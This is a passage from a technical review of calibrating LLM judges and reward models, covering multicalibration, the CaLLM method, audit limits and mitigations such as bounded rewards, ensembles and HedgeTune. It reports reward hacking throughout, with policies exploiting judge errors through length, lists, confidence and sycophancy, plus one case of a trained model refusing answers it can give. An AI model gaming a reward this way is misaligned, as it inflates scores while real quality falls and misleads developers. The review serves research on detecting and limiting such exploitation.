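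Wider score bands give steadier averages but can hide errors within a band. Suppose a developer uses 100 labels to calibrate the top tenth of scores as one band. Answers in the top 1/256 of all scores are overrated by 2 points, and the others in the band are underrated by 0.08 points, so the band is right on average. Best-of-256 nearly always picks from this band, but mostly from its upper end, so its choices are overrated by 1.2 points on average.

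The KL-regularized optimum has the same difficulty. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and λ is large enough to raise the mean by three standard deviations. Half of the new policy's answers then have scores that only 0.13% of the reference policy's answers reach, so 1,000 labeled answers from the reference policy would include about one with a score that high.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates how a judge's errors in different parts of the quality range affect a policy's win rate. When the judge misranks the best answers, the win rate can look acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapses as the divergence grows. When the judge ranks only the top 10% correctly, the win rate at moderate divergence comes close to that of a perfect judge. However, the second result does not cover adversarial answers, which are bad answers that the judge ranks above good ones from the top 10%.

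*Whether or Where?* (2026) uses calibration by score rank as a warning sign of trouble in best-of-n. This check also requires labelled outcomes. A developer can instead cap the reward at the highest score that has enough labels.

### When training departs from the exact optimum

The proof assumes that answers with the same score gain probability by the same factor. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee this, because an update that changes the probability of one answer also changes the probability of many others. Suppose again that 17% of a policy's answers to a problem are correct and 0.01% are worthless, and that the judge accepts both. Calibration lowers the score of an accepted answer from 1 to 0.9994, its true average quality. At the exact optimum, worthless answers remain about 0.06% of the accepted ones, and the mean residual is zero. But if the policy learns the worthless answer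 more easily and ends up giving it every time, the mean residual is 0.9994, even though the judge was perfectly calibrated on the reference policy.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses an example with five possible outputs to compare an exact optimum with a limited policy, which can only make outputs with a certain feature more or less common. Against one faulty judge, the exact optimum's true reward peaked at 0.666 and fell to 0.398 at λ = 20, while the limited policy's ended at 0.603. Against a second faulty judge, the limited policy ended with a true reward of 0.042 and a judge score of 0.870. Neither judge was calibrated, but the example shows why a limited policy can do better or worse than the exact optimum. The limited policy's weights depend on the feature, so outputs with equal scores can gain very different amounts of probability.

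Trained policies often fall short of the optimum. Balashankar and colleagues found a gap between standard reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which is close to optimal for win rate at a given divergence. Replacing scores with ranks narrowed the gap.

Calibration can also fail when training is repeated, because each round starts from a new reference policy. It holds if the judge stays the same and each round reaches the exact optimum, since the mix of answers at each score never changes. But developers often retrain the judge between rounds. The new judge groups the answers differently, and the previous round has already changed the mix within each new group. A correction fitted to the original policy's answers can then be wrong at every score, so the developer has to collect labels on the current policy's answers and calibrate again.

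### Multicalibration

Calibration by score alone applies the same correction to all answers with the same score. Multicalibration requires the scores to be right on average at every score within each of a large family of groups, which can overlap. One group might contain long answers, another answers to casual questions, and a third long answers to casual questions. Conditional treatment effects divide the data in a similar way, but multicalibration compares the score with true quality and does not identify what caused the difference.

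Wu and colleagues write the requirement with a function h for each group. With q for true quality, it is

mean of h(x, y) · (q(x, y) − s(x, y)) among answers with the same score = 0

for every h in the family and every score. For an ordinary group, h is 1 for members and 0 for all other answers. It can also take other values, in which case it gives some answers more weight than others.

*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) describes the usual way to achieve this. The algorithm starts with any existing score and fits a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to predict the remaining errors on labelled data. It finds the group or score band with the largest error, adjusts the scores there, and repeats until no error it can find exceeds a chosen tolerance. The number of labels needed grows with the complexity of the family and with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving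 the tolerance takes about four times as many labels.

In simulations, Ye and Li found that a random forest, a flexible model, often predicted outcomes more accurately than a linear one but had larger average errors within some groups. Decision trees corrected such errors much better than adding a constant within each score band. Using more groups and finer score bands improved calibration but could slightly reduce overall accuracy when few labels fell in each combination of group and band. Stopping the algorithm early limited this loss.

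### Calibration under a new policy

Multicalibration can also protect against a policy that departs from the exact optimum. Let w(x, y) be the new policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference policy's. This is called the density ratio. If the prompts stay the same,

mean residual under the new policy = mean of w · (s − q) over the reference policy's answers

If the family includes w, multicalibration makes the right-hand side zero. Wu and colleagues credit Kim and colleagues with the general result that a multicalibrated prediction stays calibrated under a new distribution if the family includes the density ratio. The developer needn't know in advance which of the covered policies training will produce.

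For best-of-n and the KL-regularized optimum, w depends only on the prompt and the score, so a family that covers every combination of the two is enough. This reproduces the earlier proof. For other policies, the family must also cover whatever else makes an answer more common. For example, if training favors a particular opening phrase, the family needs a function that detects it. Ye and Li show that when w is outside the family but close to a function in it, the possible error grows with the distance between w and that function.

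Even when the family contains w, a small tolerance can allow a large error under strong optimization. Ye and Li prove that when the algorithm stops, the mean of h times the error is at most

(2α/κ) · size of h

Here α is the tolerance, and κ is the fraction of the largest possible violation that the search is guaranteed to find. The size of h is its root mean square over the audit distribution. For best-of-n, the size of w is n/√(2n − 1), or roughly √(n/2). With a tolerance of 0.05 points and a perfect search (κ = 1), the bound on the mean residual is 0.15 points for best-of-4 and 1.1 points for best-of-256.

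To keep the bound fixed as n grows, the tolerance must shrink as 1/√n, so the number of labels must grow in proportion to n. Keeping a fixed number of labels in the top 1/n of scores also requires the total to grow in proportion to n. Multicalibration can share labels among similar prompts, but it still needs labels on the kinds of answers the policy is moving toward.

A stronger guarantee of accuracy requires far stricter calibration. Wu and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated prediction can be nearly as accurate as the best possible one under every distribution that the family covers. If scores take ten possible values from 0 to 1, guaranteeing a mean squared error within 0.03 of the best possible requires, under their theorem, a squared calibration error of at most about 4 · 10⁻¹⁷, which is too small for any set of human labels to verify.

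### CaLLM: treating each bias as a group

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language-model judges. Its method, CaLLM, corrects a judge that reads two answers and states how confident it is that a human would prefer the first. For each known bias, CaLLM defines groups of comparisons. The groups for length are the comparisons in which a given answer is longer than, shorter than or as long as the other. The judge's bias in a group is the largest gap in any confidence band between its average confidence and the share of humans who prefer the first answer.

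People can define groups only for biases they have thought of, so CaLLM also searches for groups automatically. It takes a language model's internal representations of the two answers, subtracts one from the other, and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. A boosting algorithm called MCGrad then looks for combinations of these numbers and the judge's original confidence where the judge is overconfident or underconfident, and corrects the confidence there.

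Whether this removes a bias depends on what the representation contains. The paper proves that in every confidence band, the remaining bias of a group is at most

[tolerance + P(band) · (missed error · missed membership + leftover error · misfit)] / P(group and band)

Missed error is the typical size of the part of the judge's error that the representation can't predict. Missed membership is the same measure applied to whether a comparison belongs to the group. Leftover error is the part of the judge's error that the representation can predict but the correction has not removed, with an allowance for imperfect calibration. Misfit measures how poorly the functions available to the algorithm approximate the predictable part of membership.

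Because the bound contains products, the method can correct a bias even if it can't identify the group, as long as the representation predicts the judge's error. But the bound divides by how common the group is, so it is weak for rare groups.

The product of missed error and missed membership can't be removed from the bound in general. The paper proves this with a construction in which the representation contains no information. For example, suppose the judge always states a confidence of 50%. Humans prefer the first answer 80% of the time in a tenth of the comparisons and 46.7% of the time in the rest. The average is 50%, so the judge is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong by 30 percentage points in the smaller group. More labels wouldn't help, because the algorithm can't tell the groups apart. Optimizing against a constant confidence doesn't push a policy toward either group, but a policy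 that drifted into one for other reasons would have a large residual.

A developer who knows about a bias can solve this problem by adding group membership to the representation. Missed membership and misfit then both become zero, and the bound reduces to the tolerance divided by the group's frequency in that band.

Correcting confidence can also reverse some of the judge's verdicts. The paper proves that accuracy improves if average confidence in the new verdicts is high enough to outweigh the remaining calibration error. For example, if the correction reverses 10% of verdicts and its average confidence in the new ones is 60%, accuracy rises by at least two percentage points, minus an allowance for the tolerance.

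### Results on five benchmarks

The researchers tested CaLLM on five sets of comparisons, with the open-weight model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. They fitted each correction on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, keeping comparisons with the same prompt together. The table shows the error for length, which is the largest cumulative gap between confidence and human preference in any length group. In the column "groups named", CaLLM also received the group memberships for position, length and model family.

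| Benchmark | Comparisons | Length error, original judge | CaLLM | CaLLM, groups named | Accuracy, original judge | Accuracy, CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 22.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 63% | 69% |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 63% | 68% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 64% | 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 86% | 93% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 12.3% | 79% | 81% |

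CaLLM reduced the length error on every benchmark, but only slightly on MT-Bench, where it had fewer than 600 labelled comparisons to learn from. Naming the groups cut the error by a further 43% to 49% on the three largest benchmarks. AlpacaEval's length correction, which uses no human labels, lowered the error on PKU only from 22.5% to 21.2%. Labels alone don't explain CaLLM's advantage, because two standard methods that also use labels, but fit a single adjustment to all comparisons, had larger errors for every bias on every benchmark.

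The position-bias results on PKU illustrate the product in the bound. A classifier did no better than chance at recovering the position groups from the representation, yet CaLLM reduced the error from 12.3% to 2.8%.

CaLLM also reduced the error on 1,000 groups that nobody had named, by a median of 52% across the benchmarks. This is weaker evidence that it catches unknown biases, because the researchers built those groups from the same kind of representation that CaLLM uses. The test therefore can't reveal a bias that the representation misses.

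The experiments did not optimize a policy against the corrected judge. They show that CaLLM can remove much of the average error within groups when the new comparisons resemble the labelled ones. An optimized policy would produce different answers, some too rare in the original data to affect the correction. The roughly 59,000 labelled comparisons from PKU, with two answers each, would contain about 13 worthless answers at the rate Lyu and colleagues measured.

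CaLLM may also miss bias that depends on the prompt, the kind that matters most for optimization. It subtracts one answer's representation from the other's, which suppresses what they share, probably including much of the information about the prompt. If a judge's length bias differs between casual questions and proofs, as in the earlier example, the correction can fix it only if the difference between the representations still indicates which kind of prompt the answers address.

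## What a test of the corrected judge can and cannot show

Developers usually test a correction on held-out answers that resemble the ones used to fit it, as the CaLLM researchers did. Whether a policy will exploit the remaining errors also depends on which answers the policy can produce. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution alone can determine which answers those are.

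### Four outcomes with the same audit

Their first theorem covers every number a developer can compute from the audit answers' original scores, corrected scores, features and true quality. These numbers include ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs, the correlation between score and length, and the mean residual. Even if the developer knows the true quality of every audit answer, all of these numbers can be identical in four situations where the correction has four different effects on the optimized policy.

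The proof keeps the judge, the correction and the audit answers fixed and varies only the reference policy. Suppose answers have three features, length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard units. The judge's score is the sum of all three, and the correction subtracts length. The features are uncorrelated among the audit answers but can be correlated among the reference policy's answers. If the features of the reference policy's answers follow a bell curve, removing length from the score lowers the mean of confidence and of quality by the reward weight times that feature's correlation with length. The table shows these changes for a reward weight of 1, relative to a policy optimized against the original judge.

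| Effect of the correction | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in mean confidence | Change in mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Success, but another bias changes | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bias substitution | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

None of these correlations exist in the audit data, so no audit score can distinguish the rows. The third row's label is a little odd, since the policy ends up with less of the untargeted bias, but Lamparth and colleagues count any change in an untargeted feature as substitution. If the correlation between length and confidence had the opposite sign, confidence would rise and the proof would still hold.

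The theorem concerns a comparison between two policies. In all four rows, the policy optimized against the corrected judge has the same mean quality and the same mean residual, each one point above the reference policy's. The rows differ only in how good the policy optimized against the original judge would have been, so they don't show that an audit fails to predict how much the corrected score will be inflated.

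A small change to the example does show this. The corrected score is confidence plus quality, so the residual is confidence. Suppose that among the reference policy's answers, confidence has a variance of 4, quality has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −1.5. At a reward weight of 1, the mean residual rises by 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 points and mean quality changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points. If confidence instead had a variance of 1 and no covariance with quality, both means would rise by 1 point. The audit scores are the same in both cases, although quality falls in the first and rises in the second.

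### When the theorem applies

The proof requires audit answers that come from a different distribution than the reference policy's. This is normal for public benchmarks, which score every reward model on the same fixed answers. The result no longer holds if a developer draws the audit answers from the reference policy and knows the reward weight λ, because the developer can then weight each answer by exp(λ · score) to estimate what either optimized policy would do. But these estimates become unreliable under strong optimization, as weighting did on long text.

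The theorem also assumes that the policy reaches the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective and that scores and features are bounded. The proof makes them bounded by cutting off the bell curves far out in their tails. The theorem further requires that no feature be a combination of the others and that each be able to vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that this last condition can fail for counts, since a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks.

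Metrics that depend only on rankings also fail to detect changes in the scale of a judge's scores. Doubling every score leaves ranking accuracy and win rates unchanged, but it affects the optimal policy in the same way as doubling the reward weight. Corrections often change the spread of the scores. In one of the paper's examples, removing a length term raises their variance from 1.25 to 2. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction.

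The choice of audit answers also affects the correction itself. In another example, the judge's score is a curved function of length, and the correction is a straight line fitted to the audit answers. When those answers are of typical length, the line has a slope of 1 and the correction lowers the optimized policy's mean quality by 0.10. When they are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the slope is −1.4 and the correction raises mean quality by 0.14, even though the judge and the reference policy are the same.

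### Adding answers from the optimized policies

By the second theorem, a developer can tell the outcomes apart by optimizing one policy against the original judge and another against the corrected judge, then measuring mean quality and the mean of each tracked feature on both policies' answers. Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these same quantities, so the proof is short and the theorem nearly restates the definitions. The theorem is useful because it specifies what to measure. It doesn't require either policy to be an exact optimum, and it also covers methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization.

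The evidence is hard to get, since it requires a second optimization run and true quality labels on both policies' answers. It covers only the features on the developer's list. Lamparth and colleagues suggest including at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and they advise developers to claim only that no substitution occurred among the features measured.

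Even for a listed feature, tracking the mean can miss a change if the feature rises on some prompts and falls on others, as length did in an earlier example. The classification also doesn't compare scores with quality, so a correction can count as a success even when the policy's score is heavily inflated.

With real data, a developer has to treat changes within sampling error as zero. Testing more features produces more false alarms. If a developer tests ten unrelated features at the 5% level and none has changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. Lamparth and colleagues accept the false alarms because they would rather flag too many substitutions than miss one.

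When quality falls, they recommend repeating the optimization with only part of the correction applied. If some fraction gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction does, they conclude that the correction removed real information about quality, but this doesn't always follow. In the table's last row, every fraction lowers quality even though length has no effect on quality and is only correlated with it among the reference policy's answers.

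### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference training, and none reported the evidence needed to establish a clean success. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting. Lamparth and colleagues found the drop for two of the five themselves, in a best-of-64 test of the fitted length curve and the removed direction.

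The other three failures involve length corrections applied during training. Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to direct preference optimization. On a summarization task with a weak KL penalty, the policy's win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. They described the drop as not statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant, but each setting had only one run. Singhal and colleagues (2024) balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data, and on one of their datasets the resulting policy lost to the uncorrected one. When Bu and colleagues (2025) tried the same method, their policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before this training.

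Twelve works found that their correction improved the policy's answers, but they did not measure enough features that the correction did not target to rule out substitution. A few tracked length or refusals, and none measured confidence, which rose in the length-penalty experiment.

The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. For example, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted a measure of sycophancy from a reward model's score. This made flattering feedback on poems less common under best-of-32 sampling, but they did not report whether the chosen feedback was good in other respects.

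These counts show how little developers have measured, but they do not estimate how often corrections fail. The twelve improvements are evidence in favor of correction. Someone who cares only about quality has reason to care about a change in an untargeted feature if the quality measure misses the harm, as multiple-choice accuracy did in the length-penalty experiment.

### Testing the mean residual for each new policy

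A simpler test uses the mean residual that Causal Judge Evaluation (Landesberg and Narayan) estimates for each new policy. It doesn't require a list of features or a second optimization run.

The developer first collects trusted labels on a small sample of answers from a base policy and uses them to calibrate the judge by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. The fitted values have the same mean as the labels. A second version combines the score with answer length before fitting the curve. The calibrated judge then scores the new policy's answers, and the developer collects trusted labels on 50 to 200 of them. If the mean residual (the label minus the calibrated score) differs significantly from zero, the developer either recalibrates with labels from the new policy or makes no claim about the new policy's absolute quality.

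The experiment compared five policies on the 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were a copy with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately poor and confusing answers. GPT-5 provided the trusted labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.

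The calibration fitted to the base policy passed the test for the copy, the new system prompt and the larger model. It failed for the unhelpful policy, where the calibrated scores were on average 0.31 above the labels, nearly a third of the scale. Landesberg and Narayan report this mean residual as −0.31 because they subtract the score from the label; as score minus quality, it is +0.31. The judge still ranked the unhelpful policy last, so the error affected its estimated quality but not its rank.

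A judge can also fail the test on ordinary answers. When GPT-4o-mini graded its own solutions to programming problems, its calibrated scores were 0.065 too high on average.

### How often the intervals contain the true value

Landesberg and Narayan also checked how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained a policy's true mean quality. Their figures leave out the unhelpful policy.

| Method | Share of intervals containing the true value |
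|---|---|
| Uncalibrated scores | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, treating the fitted curve as exact | 15% to 52% |
| Calibrated scores, allowing for uncertainty in the curve | 70% to 89% |
| The same, with the mean residual on labelled answers subtracted | 93% to 99% |

The uncalibrated intervals were narrow but centered on the wrong value. Calibration moved the estimates closer to the truth, but a curve fitted to few labels is uncertain, and ignoring this made the intervals far too narrow. The last method repeatedly refits the curve to resampled data and subtracts the mean residual, as in prediction-powered inference. Its good coverage applies to policies for which the calibration holds. For the unhelpful policy, an interval based on the base policy's labels would again be centered on the wrong value.

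Passing the test doesn't establish that the mean residual is zero. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, a sample of 100 labels gives a standard error of 0.02. A corrected judge with a true mean residual of 0.02 would pass a test at the 5% level 83% of the time. A confidence interval for the mean residual is more informative than a pass, because it shows how large an error is still consistent with the labels.

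A policy can also fail the test without exploiting anything. In a separate experiment on 9,999 pairs of answers, Landesberg and Narayan varied how often the first answer was the better one in the labelled data. The true rate in the test data was about 51%. When the rate in the labelled data was 30%, the calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low, and at 70% it was 0.14 too high. The Rogan–Gladen formula had an average error below 0.007, although it was less precise than calibration when the rates matched. By the same reasoning, a judge calibrated on a weak policy can underrate a policy that has improved. Only a positive mean residual therefore means that the score is inflated.

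### A pass for one policy says nothing about the next

None of the five policies had trained against the judge. A judge can have a mean residual of zero on one policy's answers and still strongly overrate the answers of the next policy optimized against it. In the earlier example with errors on 2% of answers, the judge would normally pass the test on the reference policy, but optimization raised the mean residual from zero to 0.77.

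How much the mean residual grows depends on the residual's variance and its covariance with quality, and the test measures neither. Landesberg and Narayan note that a zero mean can hide errors in subgroups or in the tails, and suggest a stricter version that checks the mean residual in each of ten score bands. This would reveal a judge that overrates its top-scoring answers and underrates the rest. However, it checks calibration by score only coarsely, so a wide band can still hide errors at its upper end.

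A failed test doesn't show the developer how to repair the judge for training. Subtracting 0.31 from every score would not affect training. Refitting the isotonic curve would, because it flattens the curve where higher scores no longer go with better answers, so a policy gains nothing from a higher judge score in that range. But the curve never falls, so it can't rank a good answer above a worse one that the judge scores higher. The developer would also have to test the next policy on new labels.

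Testing every new version of a policy makes a false alarm more likely over time. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined the common practice of repeating a test at the 5% level each time a new observation arrives, and found that it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. A developer who tests continuously needs a method that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole series of tests.

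Li's method detects changes in the judge by regularly having the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers. When an updated model replaced the judge without notice, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. Because the set is fixed, optimizing the policy doesn't affect the result. A developer therefore needs both the fixed set, to detect changes in the judge, and fresh labels, to detect changes in how well the judge scores the policy's answers.

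### Good overall agreement, poor choices within a prompt

Best-of-n is easier to audit than training because all the candidates come from the reference policy. A developer who labels a pool of candidates can calculate the quality of the answers best-of-n would select, for any n up to the size of the pool. But the usual statistic, the correlation between scores and quality over all answers, can be misleading even for best-of-n.

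Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a GPT-5 judge on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. The answers came from several Llama policies, and the data included a reference quality label for every answer. The main measure was recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

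The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the labels, but recovery was only 21%. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

Most of the overall correlation of 0.47 came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, which contributes √(0.26 · 0.19) · 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall figure. The rest reflects agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers, which does not help best-of-n choose among answers to one prompt.

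Ties made the choices worse. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. Landesberg then asked the judge to compare answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, so the judge could detect differences between many of the answers it had scored the same. The gain may be smaller in practice, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, and direct comparison did not always help in stricter best-of-4 tests.

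These results show that a judge can be inefficient, but they don't show that selecting by its scores does harm. Recovery was positive, so the chosen answers were better than random ones. Landesberg studied a single round of selection with a fixed judge and did not test repeated optimization. The reference labels may also contain errors, which would affect measured recovery.

### Calibration among the highest scores

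To find out whether a larger n will eventually reduce quality, a developer has to look at the top of the score range. *Whether or Where?* describes a judge by a curve Q(u), the mean quality of answers at score rank u within their prompt, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The mean quality of the answer that best-of-n chooses is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to u = 1

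As n grows, the weight n · uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1. At n = 64, about half of the weight lies in the top 1% of ranks. The paper proves that V can't have more turning points than Q. If higher-ranked answers are always at least as good on average, increasing n never lowers mean quality.

The proposed warning sign is the tail excess, the mean quality of the top-ranked answers minus the mean quality of all answers. If it is negative, the judge's top-ranked answers are worse on average than randomly chosen ones. But a positive tail excess doesn't rule out a decline. Suppose answers average 0.5 in quality, and Q rises to 0.8 before falling to 0.6 for the top-ranked answers. The tail excess is +0.1, but quality still falls once n is large enough.

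The paper tested the statistic on public sets of 32 answers per prompt, covering five kinds of task. It used half of the data to calculate the tail excess and, where this was negative, to choose a limit on n. It used the other half to check whether the limit improved the chosen answers. Quality rarely declined, and did so only in code generation. Tail excess reliably predicted where a limit would help, but only about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. The advantage of tail excess is that the same curve also indicates how large n can safely be.

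A judge's ranking accuracy doesn't always predict whether optimizing against it will lower answer quality. In one simulation where the judge's errors were largest on the worst answers, quality eventually fell even with ranking accuracy as high as 0.83.

In a controlled experiment, a real reward model (Tulu) scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, with and without the question. With the question, the share of correct choices did not clearly decline as the number of answers to choose from, n, increased. Without it, the share peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. The tail excess in the top 1% changed from +0.054 to −0.031.

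A labelled pool can't establish that selection from a larger pool is safe. If two judges have the same curve except in the top fraction δ of ranks, and quality runs from 0 to 1, their mean quality under best-of-n differs by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For an error confined to the top 0.1% of ranks, this bound is 0.016 at n = 16 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. A test with 16 answers per prompt could easily miss an error that greatly lowers quality when selecting from 1,000.

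## Limiting what a policy can gain from the judge's errors

No audit finds every error that a policy might exploit, so developers also use methods that limit how much a policy can gain from the errors that remain.

### A reward that levels off

Optimization raises the share of overrated answers because a higher score always earns a higher reward. A bounded reward weakens this premise by making each extra point worth less than the last. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use

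reward = sigmoid(score of the policy's answer − score of a reference answer)

The reward is calculated by subtracting the reward model's score for the reference policy's answer from its score for the policy's answer to the same prompt, then applying the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues averaged the reward over ten reference answers, but found that one worked about as well. If the reward model was trained on pairs, the reward is its estimate of the probability that a human would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. The reward is about 0.5 when training starts. The first point of lead over the reference answer adds 0.23, and the fifth adds only 0.01.

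Fu and colleagues compared these probabilities with the verdicts of DeepSeek-V3, a language model they used as their measure of true quality. The reward model's probability tracked the actual win rate up to about 0.8 and less closely above that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. One more point of lead still adds 0.12 to the probability, half as much as the first point adds, so the sigmoid weakens but does not remove the incentive to raise the score in the unreliable range.

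The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| ODIN's quality score, which separates out length | 0.0% |
| Score from five reward models merged by averaging their weights | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
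| Sigmoid of the lead over reference answers | 70.8% |

ODIN had improved the answers chosen by best-of-8, but the policy trained against it wrote the longest answers of all and won no comparisons. Training against the raw score also failed, so the length correction probably didn't cause the collapse, though it didn't prevent it.

Part of the sigmoid's benefit comes from steadier training. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. In some runs with other models, both the score and the win rate of the policy trained on raw scores collapsed, which exploitation can't explain.

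The formula for the optimal policy also suggests that stability matters. The KL coefficient was 0.005, which gives the reward a weight of 200. At that weight, the exact optimum favors an answer with a reward of 0.95 over one with a reward of 0.8 by a factor of e³⁰, so the bound would barely restrain a policy that reached the optimum. At a weight of 5, no answer could gain more than a factor of e⁵ (about 148) over any other, however large the judge's error. That limit would also rule out the catastrophic policies that heavy-tailed errors allow.

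The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no second network. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on the raw score, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52%, and with the sigmoid it ended near 62%. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with the raw score (84% against 81%). GRPO divides the difference between each answer's score and its group's average by the group's standard deviation, which may enlarge the differences that the sigmoid compressed. The sigmoid doesn't affect best-of-n, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

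Bounding the reward takes little compute, but it hardly improved the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, which gave the developer more time to stop the run. The pass mark in the critic experiment was an extreme form of bounded reward, and scores there still became inflated.

### Ensembles that penalize disagreement

If several judges make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates will look ordinary to the others. Combining their scores therefore reduces the variation in the residuals, the argument's first premise. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three combinations: the mean score, the lowest score, and

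mean score − c · variance of the scores

Suppose an answer is worth 5 points. If four judges give it 5 and the fifth gives it 10, the mean is 6 and the minimum is 5. With c = 0.5, the third formula gives 6 − 0.5 · 4 = 4, which is a point too low. If all five judges give it 10, all three formulas return 10.

The experiment used a gold model and five judges that differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning. A quarter of the training labels were wrong. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, choosing answers by the judges' mean score eventually lowered the gold score, but choosing by their minimum or penalized mean did not. All three methods ended with gold scores well above the average single judge's, by up to about 75%. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalized mean reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient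 0.01). A single judge needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the quality of the policy.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with judges trained on human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 judges of nearly equal accuracy. Judges from different pretraining runs disagreed more than judges from the same run, and ensembles of them worked better. When such an ensemble chose among candidate summaries, its choice beat a summary from the original policy 90.0% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for one judge.

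But policies trained with reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the judges shared. With an ensemble trained on conversations, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the judges scored factual accuracy instead, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the judges had learned the same associations and extended them in the same way to unfamiliar answers. Disagreement between judges can help reveal errors specific to one judge, but not errors they all share (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026).

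Adding more judges helps little when their errors are correlated. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, work this out for questions with two possible answers and judges whose scores follow a bell curve. In their model, m equally good judges whose scores have a correlation of η are worth

m / (1 + η · (m − 1))

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

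Language-model judges make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation is higher between models from the same developer and between models that are individually more accurate, so choosing better judges may make an ensemble less diverse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluators first improved at school arithmetic, but later its accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The same had happened with a single evaluator. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which judges underrate a certain kind of correct answer. The trained model then refuses to give answers of that kind even though it is able to, and using a jury of judges doesn't prevent this.

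### Selection strength set by labelled answers

A developer can also leave the judge as it is and stop optimizing before quality falls. This limits how far the share of overrated answers can rise. HedgeTune, the method Khalaf and colleagues developed, uses labelled answers to estimate Q(u), the mean quality at score rank u. The best number of candidates is then the n at which quality stops rising:

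∫ Q(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, from u = 0 to u = 1

For example, suppose quality rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.98 as the score rank rises, but the top 2% of answers are worthless. The mean quality of the chosen answer is 0.48 for one random draw, peaks at 0.74 with seven candidates, and falls to 0.26 with 64. A sample of 200 labelled answers would contain about four worthless ones, usually enough to reveal the decline. If only the top 0.1% were worthless, quality would peak at about 31 candidates. A sample of 200 would then have an 82% chance of containing no worthless answers, in which case the developer would see no reason for a limit.

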